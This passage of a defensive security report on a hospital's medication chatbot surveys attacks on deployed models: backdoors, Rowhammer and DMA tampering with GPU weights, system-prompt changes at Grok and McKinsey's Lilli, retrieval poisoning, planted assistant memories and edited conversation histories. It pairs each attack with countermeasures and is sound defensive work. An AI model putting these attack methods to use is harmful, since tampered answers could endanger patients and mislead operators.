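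Most of these results come from attackers who made no effort to evade the defence. Hughes and colleagues also tried training backdoored models to stay close to the original on every input without the trigger, which should make the backdoor harder to find by comparison with a clean model. The trigger still produced negative answers in about 68% of trials, excluding the 8-billion-weight models, whose general abilities collapsed. But the same constraint mostly prevented backdoors that suppress refusals. Sun and colleagues found a similar trade-off between hiding a backdoor and keeping it effective when they varied the wording of the planted content. All 12 attacks became weaker, and their method caught the two that still worked. But another attack, which rotated among five names for the same thing, remained effective and escaped detection.

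An attacker can also plant a backdoor that stays inactive until the deployer fine-tunes the model. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one such backdoor, as well as others whose trigger is spread over a whole conversation. A base model with the first kind could pass every test when the hospital downloaded it, then begin to misbehave after training on 20,000 harmless records. The hospital should therefore scan both the base model and the fine-tuned model, and repeat the scan after any attempt at repair. If the tests confirm a backdoor in the base model, starting again with a different model is safer than trying to repair the first.

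## Securing the servers, chips and devices that run the chatbot

When the hospital's chatbot starts, the serving software checks the signature on the 16-gigabyte model file, copies the weights into the GPU's memory and answers from that copy until the next restart, which may be months away. Normally nothing checks the copy again. Someone who alters the copy changes the chatbot's answers, even though the file on disk still matches its hash.

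### How weights change in memory

A program with full control of the server can write to this memory directly, and so can some of the server's hardware. Network cards and GPUs use direct memory access (DMA) to exchange data with main memory without going through the main processor. This saves time, but a malicious device can use it to read or alter other programs' data. Servers have a component called an IOMMU that, when switched on, confines each device to its own area of memory. A third method, called Rowhammer, uses electrical interference between neighbouring memory cells to change the weights without permission to write to them.

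Restarting the chatbot undoes a change made only in memory, since the software loads a fresh copy from disk, but it also destroys the evidence. An attacker who controls the server's firmware can repeat the change after every restart.

The hospital could have a program hash the weights in memory every hour. The program would need to compute the reference hash just after loading, because serving software may rearrange the weights as it loads them. These checks would catch accidental errors and careless intruders, but an intruder with full control of the server could also alter the checking program.

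### The Eclypsium demonstration

In October 2026, CNN reported that Eclypsium, a security company in Portland, had altered the answers of AI models by tampering with the hardware they ran on. In one test, the researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a model on tampered hardware advised a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the researchers said the user would not notice it.

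The attacker generally has to be on a network that reaches the server's baseboard management controller (BMC) or data processing unit (DPU). The BMC is a small computer that lets administrators manage the server remotely, and the DPU is another that takes over work such as networking and encryption from the main processor. Certain security settings must also be off. The attacker can then read and change the code and data in the server's memory from the DPU.

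In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael describe an attack of this kind on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU. They bypassed the check that should stop unapproved software from starting on the DPU, installed their own code and launched a DMA attack on the server. NVIDIA claims that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass the security policies that BlueField enforces. That claim is about attackers who have taken over the server and want to get past the DPU, whereas Lyakhov and Michael took over the DPU first.

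NVIDIA told CNN that the research contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that the protections depend on how customers configure and use them. Both statements can be true, because the attack works only when some protections are off. Two outside specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible, and one said the attacks were fundamentally the same as any other direct memory access (DMA) attack. CNN gives no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably an attacker could produce a particular wrong answer.

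Some servers probably run with these protections off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that the IOMMU is disabled by default in the BIOS, the settings a server reads as it starts. The hospital should check this setting on both its servers.

NVIDIA announced a new security platform in September, which CNN describes as partly a defence against hardware attacks. Associated Press' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026) describes only the platform's controls on AI agents, including a monitor that runs on a separate chip. Without more evidence, the hospital should not count the platform as protection for weights in memory.

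### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell and arrange the cells in rows. Reading one row many times in quick succession makes charge leak from the rows beside it, and a cell that loses enough charge flips from 1 to 0 or the reverse. In a Rowhammer attack, a program does this to change data it has no permission to access. To prevent this, memory chips restore the charge in every row many times a second. They also track which rows a program reads unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows more often. Attackers evade this tracking by overwhelming it with reads of decoy rows.

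Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits on a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. They produced eight flips across the four memory banks they attacked. A single flip could reduce the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

One bit can do so much damage because of how computers store numbers. A 16-bit weight has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent (which sets the scale), and ten for the digits. Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 usually multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768.

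A chatbot with such a weight would probably produce obvious nonsense, and the hospital would restart it. An attacker would need more control to change the dose it gives for one drug without affecting other answers. The researchers who inserted false biomedical facts into a model changed 1.1% of its weights, which would be 88 million weights in the hospital's model.

In 2026, researchers found ways to make changes on that scale by flipping bits in the GPU's page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations and keep programs out of each other's data. An attacker who flips the right bit in one table can make it point to another table and then rewrite the second table. The attacker's program can then read and write anything in the GPU's memory.

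Two teams did this independently, with attacks called GDDRHammer and GeForge. Hu, Brown and colleagues point out in *GDDRHammer* that the earlier study had tested only one GPU. They tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory and produced about 64 times as many bit flips on average, according to *GPU Memory Exploits*, by the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams. Both teams then gained control of the server's main memory, but only with the IOMMU off.

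In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a third attack, again on an A6000, that worked with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some of its driver's data. The driver is the software through which the operating system controls the card. It trusts that data, and by corrupting it the team gained full control of the server. They also changed a single instruction in a mathematics library in the GPU's memory, which reduced models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. An hourly hash of the weights would not have detected this, because the weights did not change.

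The usual advice was to switch on error-correcting memory, or ECC, which stores extra check bits with the data. GPUHammer and GPUBreach both assumed ECC was off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies renting out workstation cards with ECC off by default. On these cards, ECC can slow programs by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of the memory.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then defeated ECC on an A6000. The card keeps one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. But the card can mistake three flips for one and "correct" a bit that was right. Earlier attacks produced too few flips for two or three to fall in the same 16 bytes. GPUThor produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four card models with ECC off. With ECC on, four memory banks of the A6000 had 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct,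 and one that it did not recognise.

Each detected error shuts the GPU down and forces a reset. The researchers estimate that an attack causing about one such error an hour could put a cloud server out of action for 5.5 hours a day. The shutdown takes up to 10 milliseconds, and the attacker's program can use the altered data until then. That was long enough to take over the server if the IOMMU was off. The unrecognised error did not stop the GPU, and the team used it to gain full control even with the IOMMU on. The team took about four days to find suitable memory locations and could then gain control of memory in under two minutes.

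The researchers behind GPUThor, a Rowhammer attack on Nvidia cards, tested it against error correction (ECC) only on the A6000. They rented the other three card models from a cloud company that did not let customers switch ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* nonetheless reports that the attack gives full control on all four models with ECC on.

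| Attack | Hardware tested | Access needed | Effect of ECC | Effect of IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | An ordinary program on a GPU shared with the victim | Corrects the flips | None; the attack stays within the GPU's memory |
| GDDRHammer | 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory | An ordinary program on the GPU | Corrects the flips | Protects the server's main memory |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | An ordinary program on the GPU | Corrects the flips | Does not prevent a takeover |
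| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000; with ECC on, A6000 only | An ordinary program on the GPU | Corrects single flips; crashes and takeover remain possible | Blocked the takeover that used detected errors, but not the one that used the unrecognised error |

GPUThor produced no bit flips on the tested cards with newer GDDR6 memory, GDDR6X or high-bandwidth memory (HBM). NVIDIA's A100 and H100 data-centre GPUs use HBM, and the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams also consider those two models safe for now. This protection may not last, since GPUHammer cites laboratory tests in which special equipment flipped bits in an older type of HBM. NVIDIA issued a security notice about GPUThor on 21 August 2026, and the exploit code is due to become public on 15 November, according to The Next Web.

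All four attacks require the attacker to run a program on the GPU, which a patient who can only type questions cannot do. Another customer sharing the GPU can do it, and so can an intruder who has reached the server through a malicious package, such as the altered versions of LiteLLM, even without administrator rights.

### Defences, from the management network to the processor

The hospital should start by putting its management hardware, the BMCs and DPUs, on a separate network that only administrators can reach, because a BMC can replace a server's firmware even while the server is off. A BMC's login page alone is weak protection. NVIDIA reports that its researchers obtained all the usernames and passwords for one BMC by examining its firmware. The passwords were encrypted, but the firmware stored the keys beside them. CNN reports that the security researcher HD Moore disclosed more BMC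 flaws in the summer of 2026.

Administrative tools often end up on the open internet by mistake. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that more than 2,000 GPU servers let anyone reach an NVIDIA monitoring tool without a login. An outsider could crash the tool, and operators would then be unable to see memory errors, among other things. NVIDIA has released a fix, but keeping the tool on a separate network would have protected the servers even before anyone found the flaw.

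The next defence is signed firmware. The manufacturer signs each version, and the BMC refuses to install anything without a valid signature. But *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes flaws, found by the security company Binarly, that let an attacker who already controlled a BMC install malicious firmware without triggering the check. Rented servers carry an additional risk from previous customers. Eclypsium, which sells firmware checks, says it found a way in 2019 to plant code in a BMC that remained after the server passed to another customer and after the operating system was reinstalled.

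Verified boot extends the signature checks to everything that runs as the server starts. A small program built permanently into a chip checks the firmware, the firmware checks the program that loads the operating system, and that program checks the operating system. Each stage stops if the next has no valid signature. The hospital can add the serving software to the end of this chain, and the serving software then checks the model file. Without the earlier stages, an intruder could replace the serving software with a version that skips the model check. Verified boot does not detect changes made after the server has started, and the BlueField-3 attack shows that a flaw in one stage can defeat it.

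ECC remains worthwhile despite GPUThor, because it corrects accidental errors and most deliberate flips. It also counts the errors it corrects, and a sudden rise may reveal an attack. Staff should not rely on the count alone, however. *GPUThor* found that the counter largely stops after a few thousand errors, and that silent errors do not trigger the repair process an administrator would otherwise notice. ECC in a server's main memory has weaknesses too. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated an attack on DDR4 servers that used it.

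Renting whole machines keeps other customers' programs off the hospital's GPUs, which blocks Rowhammer attacks from those customers. The hospital should also keep its own unrelated programs off the chatbot's GPU. If its research department runs experiments there in quiet hours, a malicious package in one of them could attack the chatbot.

Confidential computing also protects the chatbot from the company that owns the machine. The processor encrypts the chatbot's memory and keeps out other software, including the cloud company's administrative tools. A suitable GPU extends this protection to the weights it holds, so a DMA attack from a compromised DPU should fail to change them. The hospital still needs proof that the machine is protected, because a dishonest administrator could run an ordinary one and claim it was protected.

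### How attestation works

Attestation supplies this proof in the form of signed evidence from the hardware about the firmware and software it is running. The hospital would store its fine-tuned weights on the rented servers in encrypted form and keep the key on a small computer in its own building, called the verifier. A server would then go through six steps each time it started:

1. Measure the software. As each component loads, the server computes its hash and combines it with a running hash in a protected part of the processor. Software that starts later can add to the running hash but cannot erase what came before.
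2. Receive a challenge. The verifier sends a fresh random number. Without it, an intruder could record a genuine report from a healthy server and replay it after tampering with the machine.
3. Sign the report. The processor signs the measurements, the random number and a new public key created for this session. It uses a signing key that ordinary software cannot read. The GPU produces a similar report about itself.
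4. Check the report. The verifier confirms that the signing keys belong to genuine chips, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurements match values the hospital has approved. It also rejects old firmware with known flaws.
5. Release the key. If every check passes, the verifier encrypts the key to the weights with the session's public key, so that only the machine that produced the report can read it.
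6. Load the model. The server decrypts the weights, checks the signature on the model file and starts answering.

If an intruder alters the serving software to remove warnings from answers, the software's hash will no longer match an approved value. The verifier then withholds the key, and the chatbot does not start.

The intruder could instead load the public base model, which needs no key. To prevent this, the verifier should also control the certificate that identifies the server to the hospital's website. A server that failed attestation could not then answer patients at all.

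Cyber Security News (2026) likewise advises operators to release keys only after successful attestation and to log every attestation and firmware change. Most of the work comes from legitimate updates, because a new driver changes the measurements and staff must approve the new values before installing the driver. If the cloud company updates firmware without notice, both servers could fail their next check.

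A successful attestation shows which software the server loaded, but that software may still have bugs. An intruder who exploits one later may change the chatbot's answers without changing the measurements. Regular restarts help a little because they remove anything that exists only in memory and require a new attestation report.

### Attacks by people who can touch the server

Confidential computing is weaker against someone who can open the machine. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium extracted sensitive information from protected cloud servers with a home-made device that cost less than €50. The attack, Battering RAM, uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. The attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. Intel and AMD issued software fixes after BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, but the university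 says Battering RAM shows that the underlying hardware design is still vulnerable.

The most serious result of such an attack would be theft of the key that signs attestation reports. A thief could then sign a false report for an unprotected machine, and the verifier would release the weights to it. The hospital can accept reports only from the two processors it rents, rather than from any genuine chip, but this does not help if the stolen key belongs to one of those two.

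The few people who could attack the hospital this way include the cloud company's technicians, repair contractors and anyone who handled the server before installation. Locks, cameras and a rule that technicians work in pairs protect against them better than any setting the hospital can change. Attestation still helps against the much larger group who might attack over a network.

### Choices for the hospital's two servers

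The hospital first has to choose a GPU. An A6000 has enough memory for the hospital's 16 gigabytes of weights, so a cloud company might well suggest one as a cheap option. The hospital should pay more for a card with HBM if it can, since none of these attacks has worked on one. If it has to use an A6000, it should rent the whole machine, insist on ECC, switch on the IOMMU and allow no other programs on the GPU. Staff can check the ECC and IOMMU settings themselves from the operating system, and should recheck them after every firmware update, which may restore the defaults.

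The cloud company controls the BMC and DPU, so the hospital should get written answers from it on whether customers' machines can reach the management network, whether the company reinstalls all firmware between customers, and how soon it installs security fixes. A company that cannot answer these questions is a poor choice even if its servers support confidential computing.

Confidential computing comes last because it costs more and the cheaper measures block attacks that are more likely. It is worth buying if the hospital has someone to maintain the list of approved measurements. Not all hardware supports every version. According to Cyber Security News, NVIDIA's Protected PCIe version requires a system with eight H100 or H200 GPUs. A model with 8 billion weights needs far less, so the hospital should ask for a protected machine with a single GPU.

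Having two servers makes updates safer because staff can update one, approve its new measurements and test its answers while the other serves patients. They should also use separate administrator accounts for the two machines, so that one stolen password does not give control of both. If neither server passes attestation, the website should show the pharmacy's telephone number. An intruder could also use any switch that lets staff skip the check in an emergency.

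### Phones, office computers and kiosks

Even if the servers are secure, malicious software on the user's device can tamper with the chatbot's answer. Encryption protects the answer only on its way to the device. How much the hospital can do about such software depends on who owns the device and who is using it.

A patient's phone is outside the hospital's control. Most phones have a locked boot process, a form of verified boot that the owner cannot easily switch off. It allows the phone to start only an operating system signed by its maker, so it is hard for malware to replace the system. But other apps on the phone may still be harmful, and the owner may be dishonest. Anyone can also write a program that sends the server the same kinds of messages as the hospital's app.

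The server should therefore check everything the phone sends. If the app labels each request "patient" or "pharmacist", a patient could change the label to get the fuller dosing information meant for pharmacists, so the server should look up the user's role from the login instead. The server should also store the system prompt and the conversation. If the phone sent back the whole conversation with each question, the user could insert an answer that the chatbot never gave, and the model would treat that answer as its own.

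The hospital owns its office computers and can decide what runs on them. It should use locked boot there too, allow only approved programs, and restrict browser extensions, which can often rewrite the text on a page. These computers need more attention than patients' phones, because a pharmacist who reads an altered dose may give it to many people.

Staff may also run models on their own computers, outside the hospital's checks. Network Security Magazine's *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a flaw in an NVIDIA program that set up Ollama on Windows so that other machines could reach it without a login. A malicious web page could take control of Ollama and add hidden instructions to the model's chat template. Nobody had reported a real attack by 25 August. The hospital can avoid this kind of problem by having staff use the central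 chatbot for any question about a patient.

Strangers use the hospital's waiting-room kiosk unsupervised, and if one of them successfully tampered with it, everyone who used it afterwards would be affected. A locked boot process stops a visitor from restarting the kiosk with another operating system from a USB stick. The hospital should also lock the case, cover the ports and clear each conversation when the user leaves. The kiosk's account on the server should allow only what an anonymous patient may do, so that a thief who copied its password could do no more than that.

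Cheap hardware is also vulnerable to bit flips. *OpenGL GPU-Based Rowhammer Attack (Work in Progress)* (2025) describes an attack on the Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that might run a kiosk. The attack uses the device's built-in graphics processor, and the attacker would first have to run a program on the device. If the kiosk only displays pages and the model stays on the servers, the attack could alter what appears on that kiosk's screen but not the answers other patients receive.

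## Controlling changes to instructions, reference documents and stored memory

A signed model on a well-protected server can still give wrong answers if someone changes the text that goes into it. At the hospital, that text includes the system prompt, passages from the 5,000 leaflets, any notes the chatbot has stored about the patient, and the conversation so far. These are the easiest parts of a chatbot to alter because they are ordinary text, and an attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning to change them. Staff change some of them often, so one more change attracts little attention. A change can also affect the next answer, whereas a poisoned training record has no effect until someone retrains the model.

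### The Grok and Lilli prompts

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For several hours, Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed the problem. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated company policy. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one bypassed it. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that xAI did not say who was responsible.

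xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. A second such change within about three months suggests that the company had not fixed the weakness the first time.

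Publishing a prompt does not prove that the chatbot is using it. In July 2025, xAI blamed a run of antisemitic posts partly on a sentence in Grok's system prompt. Software developer Simon Willison found that the sentence never appeared in the history of the published prompts. He recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

On 28 February 2026, an AI agent built by the security company CodeWall found flaws in Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consulting firm McKinsey. Part of Lilli's web interface required no login and passed some of the text it received to the database as commands. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent had read and write access to the whole production database within two hours. That database also held Lilli's system prompts, so an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command. CodeWall does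 not claim to have changed any prompts, and says it tested only enough to confirm the flaws.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability and says that the firm fixed it within hours. McKinsey's investigation, supported by an outside forensics company, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. The statement does not mention the prompts or write access. CodeWall sells security testing and benefits from a dramatic story, but its founder told The Stack that McKinsey staff had read and amended his account before publication. It is therefore plausible that an intruder could have changed the prompts, but neither company reports that anyone did.

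CodeWall also warns that a changed prompt leaves no trace in the logs, but most databases can record every change and who made it if the operator turns that feature on.

### Releasing a new system prompt

The hospital should release a new system prompt as carefully as it would new software, in six steps:

1. Keep every version. A version control system stores each version of the prompt with its author, date and reason for the change. It should also hold the search settings, such as how many leaflet passages the model receives.
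2. Require a second person's approval. The software should refuse any change that only its author has approved. It should also mark the changed lines, so that the reviewer cannot easily miss a deleted warning.
3. Compare the answers. Staff ask the chatbot the same few hundred questions with the old prompt and the new one, and a pharmacist reads the answers that differ.
4. Sign the release. The signature should cover the prompt and its version number, and the service should reject numbers lower than the current one. Otherwise, an intruder could put back an old prompt whose signature was still valid.
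5. Give the running service read-only access. The service checks the signature each time it loads the prompt, and its account has no permission to change the file. It does need to save conversations, so these should go in a separate database.
6. Record the version used. The service logs the prompt's hash with every answer, so that staff can tell which answers a bad version affected.

Signed releases and read-only access would probably have kept an intruder from rewriting Lilli's prompts, though not from reading them. They might also have prevented the Grok incident, depending on how the person got around the review. They would block a direct edit on the server, but not a change by someone who also controlled the signing key.

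Staff may need to correct a prompt at night, so the hospital should have two people on call who can approve an urgent change together. An override that one person can use alone defeats the purpose of the review. Restoring the last approved version is usually quicker than writing a new one.

### How a planted document reaches an answer

When the hospital sets up its chatbot, a program splits each leaflet into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each patient's question the same way. The software then gives the model the question and the passages, perhaps five, whose numbers are closest to the question's.

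A planted text changes the chatbot's answer only if the search selects it and the model bases its answer on it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, designed an attack to achieve both. They planted five short texts for each of 100 questions in a store of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. Although the attacker could not read the store or query the model, the chatbot, using GPT-4, gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. Texts that were selected but didn't lead the model to the attacker's answer did little harm. When the team planted copies of the question itself, the search nearly always selected them, but the attack success rate was only 3%.

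A larger store offered little protection. With Google's PaLM 2 model, the attack worked on 97% of questions using this store, 99% using one with 5.2 million texts and 91% using one with 8.8 million. A planted text only has to match the question better than other texts on the same subject, no matter how many texts the store holds on other subjects.

The researchers made the attack easier by having the search return five texts, the same number they had planted for each question. The attack succeeded less often when the search returned more texts, because the extra ones were genuine. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) says that PoisonedRAG works only if planted texts outnumber correct ones among the retrieved texts. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) found that fewer may be enough. With five planted passages, 90 of 100 questions switched to the attacker's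 answer, and in most of those cases a single planted passage could produce the same result. Removing all the planted passages eliminated the attacker's answer in 87 of the 90 cases.

In many working chatbots, a second model called a reranker reads each passage from the first search alongside the question and keeps the best ones. The PoisonedRAG experiments described above left out this step. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six language models with and without document splitting and reranking. With both steps, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 84–93% to 12–17%. Splitting often broke up the planted text, and the reranker preferred passages that answered the question clearly on their own.

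Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for such systems that succeeded 89–96% of the time, assuming the attacker had models similar to the chatbot's. Four published defences reduced its success rate to 65–86%. The low figures for PoisonedRAG therefore reflect an older attack that was badly suited to newer systems, and the hospital should not treat a reranker as a security measure.

Those tests used general-knowledge questions. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) used two smaller collections, one of scientific papers and one of medical texts. Five planted documents aimed at a single question made up 0.10–0.14% of each collection, which implies that each held about 3,600 to 5,000 documents, close to the size of the hospital's store. The researchers scored how well the search ranked relevant documents, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planted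 documents lowered the score from 0.465 to 0.183 for the scientific papers and from 0.267 to 0.160 for the medical texts. The study measured only the search, so it doesn't show how many answers would have been wrong.

The search in that test matched text by both meaning and keyword, a combination some developers recommend as a defence. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) found that this made attacks considerably harder, but attacks designed for both kinds of matching still succeeded 20–44% of the time.

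The hospital's attacker may not need any of these techniques. *DenialRAG* (2026) argues that a realistic attacker might be able to change one entry in an internal knowledge base but not plant several coordinated documents. Editing a genuine leaflet is a particularly effective form of this attack because the leaflet already matches questions about its medicine and answers them clearly. The search and the reranker will still select it after someone changes a number.

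The best defence for a closed store like the hospital's is to control which documents enter it and who can change them. Each leaflet should go through the same approval and signing as a training record, and the chatbot's account should be able to search the store but not edit it. Under certain conditions, some retrieval methods can also guarantee that a few planted documents will not change an answer.

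### Chatbots that search the live web

A deployer cannot approve every page on the web, so a chatbot that searches it will sometimes read text written by an attacker. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested this with research agents, which find and analyse data on their own. The researchers planted falsified datasets and ran agents based on Claude, Codex and Gemini 450 times. The agents reached the attacker's false conclusion in about half of the runs, and the attack partly succeeded in another 10%. The attack worked on all three systems, including when the agents received instructions that the researchers labelled "critical". A research agent handles data differently from a chatbot answering a patient, so the rate for medical questions could be higher or lower.

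*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) points out that the same public discussion pages keep appearing in searches on related questions. An attacker who can post on such a page may reach many users' agents without needing a website. A deployer can reduce this risk by excluding forums and comment sections from the search.

These experiments start with a planted text that the system has some chance of finding, so they do not show how often chatbots find propaganda when ordinary people ask questions. Researchers disagree about this, particularly about the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that republish the same stories in many languages. Some think the large number of pages pushes false claims into chatbots' answers. Others think chatbots cite these sites mainly when few reliable pages address a question. False claims should be concentrated in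 answers on obscure subjects if a lack of reliable pages is the cause, but should also appear in answers on well-covered subjects if the number of Pravda pages is.

Test questions that repeat the wording of a propaganda story are more likely to lead to the sites that published it, so they will tend to produce higher rates than the questions people normally ask. The publishers a chatbot usually cites also matter. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) examined this for political questions in the United States and Japan, using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search. It argues that experiments with planted pages alone cannot measure a chatbot's exposure.

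A lack of reliable pages more easily explains why ChatGPT suggested bixonimania, an invented eye condition, to users, since nobody else had written about it. The hospital would face a similar problem with a rarely used drug. If it ever added web search, it should limit the search to a short list of sites, such as the medicines regulator's and the drug manufacturers', and show patients which page an answer came from.

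### Stored memory and prewritten links

Microsoft found that 31 companies had tried to plant notes in assistants' memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons. The companies needed little technical skill to do this. Microsoft traced the buttons to free tools that their makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory", and a website owner could add a button by installing a plugin.

The most aggressive prompts were written to store complete advertisements. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a site may trust strangers' comments on it, although Microsoft did not test this.

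Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. It also advises organisations to search their email and chat messages for links that open an AI assistant and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". The hospital could use this search to find out whether staff had received or clicked such links, but someone would still have to check the assistant's memory to see whether the attempt had worked. A link behind a button on a web page may never appear in these messages, so the hospital should also search its web traffic records.

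If the hospital gave its own chatbot a memory, it should limit what the chatbot can store. The website should never automatically submit a question that arrives in a link. The chatbot should show the patient each new note and ask for confirmation before saving it, and the software should not let text from a leaflet create a note. Each note should include its date and the conversation it came from. Because a mistake about allergies could cause serious harm, they should come from the patient's medical record, which only staff can change.

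### Conversation history that a user can edit

The chatbot on train operator Eurostar's website sent the whole conversation to the company's server with each new message. The server signed messages that had passed its content checks, but it verified only the latest message's signature. Ross Donald, of the security company Pen Test Partners, found that he could change earlier messages in his browser and then send a harmless one, as Willing explains in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (2025). The server passed the altered conversation to the model, and Donald got the model to reveal its name and system prompt.

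The server also accepted made-up conversation numbers. Donald thought an attacker might use this to insert content into another customer's chat, but he did not test it. In City AM's article *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar said that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing its findings in December 2025, but also quotes Donald as unsure whether Eurostar had fully fixed every problem. Donald's first report, in June, had gone unanswered for weeks. The hospital should give researchers an address for reporting flaws and make sure someone reads the messages.

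mldangelo, who works on a tool for testing chatbots, argues that most of these findings were not real vulnerabilities. Donald did not reach anyone else's data, and any user can steer a public chatbot by typing something different. That is a fair assessment of the harm shown at Eurostar. The same flaw would matter more at the hospital if a pharmacist relied on the conversation when advising a patient, or if the chatbot used it to create a lasting note.

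The flaw is also common. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) found eight chatbot plugins, used by 8,000 websites in total, that did not check whether the conversation they received was genuine. Seven of them also let the sender insert messages that the model treats as the operator's instructions. The plugins' control panels did not show website owners any sign of such an attack.

Keeping the conversation on the server prevents this, and the hospital should do so for chats on patients' phones. If the conversation has to travel to the user's device and back, the server should sign all of it together, in order, with the conversation number. Separate signatures on each message would still let someone delete a message or copy one from another conversation.

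### One altered leaflet

Suppose the leaflet for a painkiller gives a maximum of 8 tablets in 24 hours, and someone changes the 8 to 18. The leaflet makes up only 0.02% of the store, but the search will select it for most questions about the painkiller's maximum dose. Which control stops the change depends on who makes it and where.

| How the dose changes | Control that stops it | How it would show if the control failed |
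|---|---|---|
| An intruder edits the stored leaflet | The program that prepares leaflets for searching rejects any that do not match their signed hash | The stored leaflet differs from the manufacturer's copy |
| An intruder edits the passage that the search program copied from the leaflet | The chatbot's software checks the passage's hash before giving it to the model | The chatbot gives a different dose from the leaflet it cites |
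| A pharmacist submits a false revision | A second pharmacist compares the new dose with the manufacturer's leaflet | Answers change on the day of the revision, and the log names its author and approver |
| The manufacturer supplies a leaflet with the wrong dose | A program compares the dose with an independent medicines reference and alerts a pharmacist | Other manufacturers' leaflets for the same drug give a different maximum |
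| An author and an approver conspire | Neither signing nor review stops it; the comparison with a medicines reference may, if they cannot override it | Someone outside the team notices the dose |

Staff could easily overlook the copied passages. If each leaflet yields 20 passages, the search program holds 100,000 of them. An intruder could change one while the original leaflet still matched its hash, so the hospital should hash and sign the passages too. The software needs to check only the five it is about to use, so patients will not notice any delay.

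A reviewer is more likely to catch the false revision if the software highlights every changed number. Leaflets often change in harmless ways, such as a new company address, and a reviewer who reads dozens of these changes may miss one altered digit. A pharmacist should separately approve any change to a dose, an interval or an age limit after checking it against the manufacturer's leaflet.

If every control failed, a patient who asked about the painkiller would read that 18 tablets a day was safe, with a reference to an apparently genuine leaflet that made the answer more convincing. A link to the manufacturer's website would be more useful than one to the hospital's copy, because the patient or a pharmacist could see that the doses differed. A routine test question about that painkiller might reveal the error sooner.

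The chatbot should also log the hash of every passage it uses. Once someone noticed the wrong dose, staff could find every conversation in which the model had received the altered passage and contact the patients who had logged in. Patients who had used the waiting-room kiosk would be much harder to trace.

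## What can be guaranteed about accuracy

Before the hospital opens its chatbot to patients, its managers will want to know how often the answers are wrong. A supplier may offer an accuracy guarantee, but that can mean four different things.

| Claim | Example | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The model answered 92% of a public set of medical questions correctly | Those questions | The questions that patients ask |
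| Statistical bound | With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.1% of answers are wrong | Questions like those in the test | Rare subjects, hidden triggers and later changes |
| Certified robustness | No 14 planted training records can change this answer | Tampering up to the stated amount | Whether the answer is correct; larger attacks |
| Contractual promise | The supplier refunds a month's fees if more than 0.1% of answers are wrong | Part of the cost of failure | Harm to patients |

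A contract can require the supplier to compensate the hospital for errors, but a refund won't help a patient who has taken 18 tablets instead of 8. This term is also hard to enforce unless the contract states what counts as an error, who grades the answers and which questions they use. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to put security requirements in their contracts. For a deployer that rents its model, one of the most useful would be advance notice of any change to the model, because a change makes earlier test results unreliable.

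### How many correct answers support a bound

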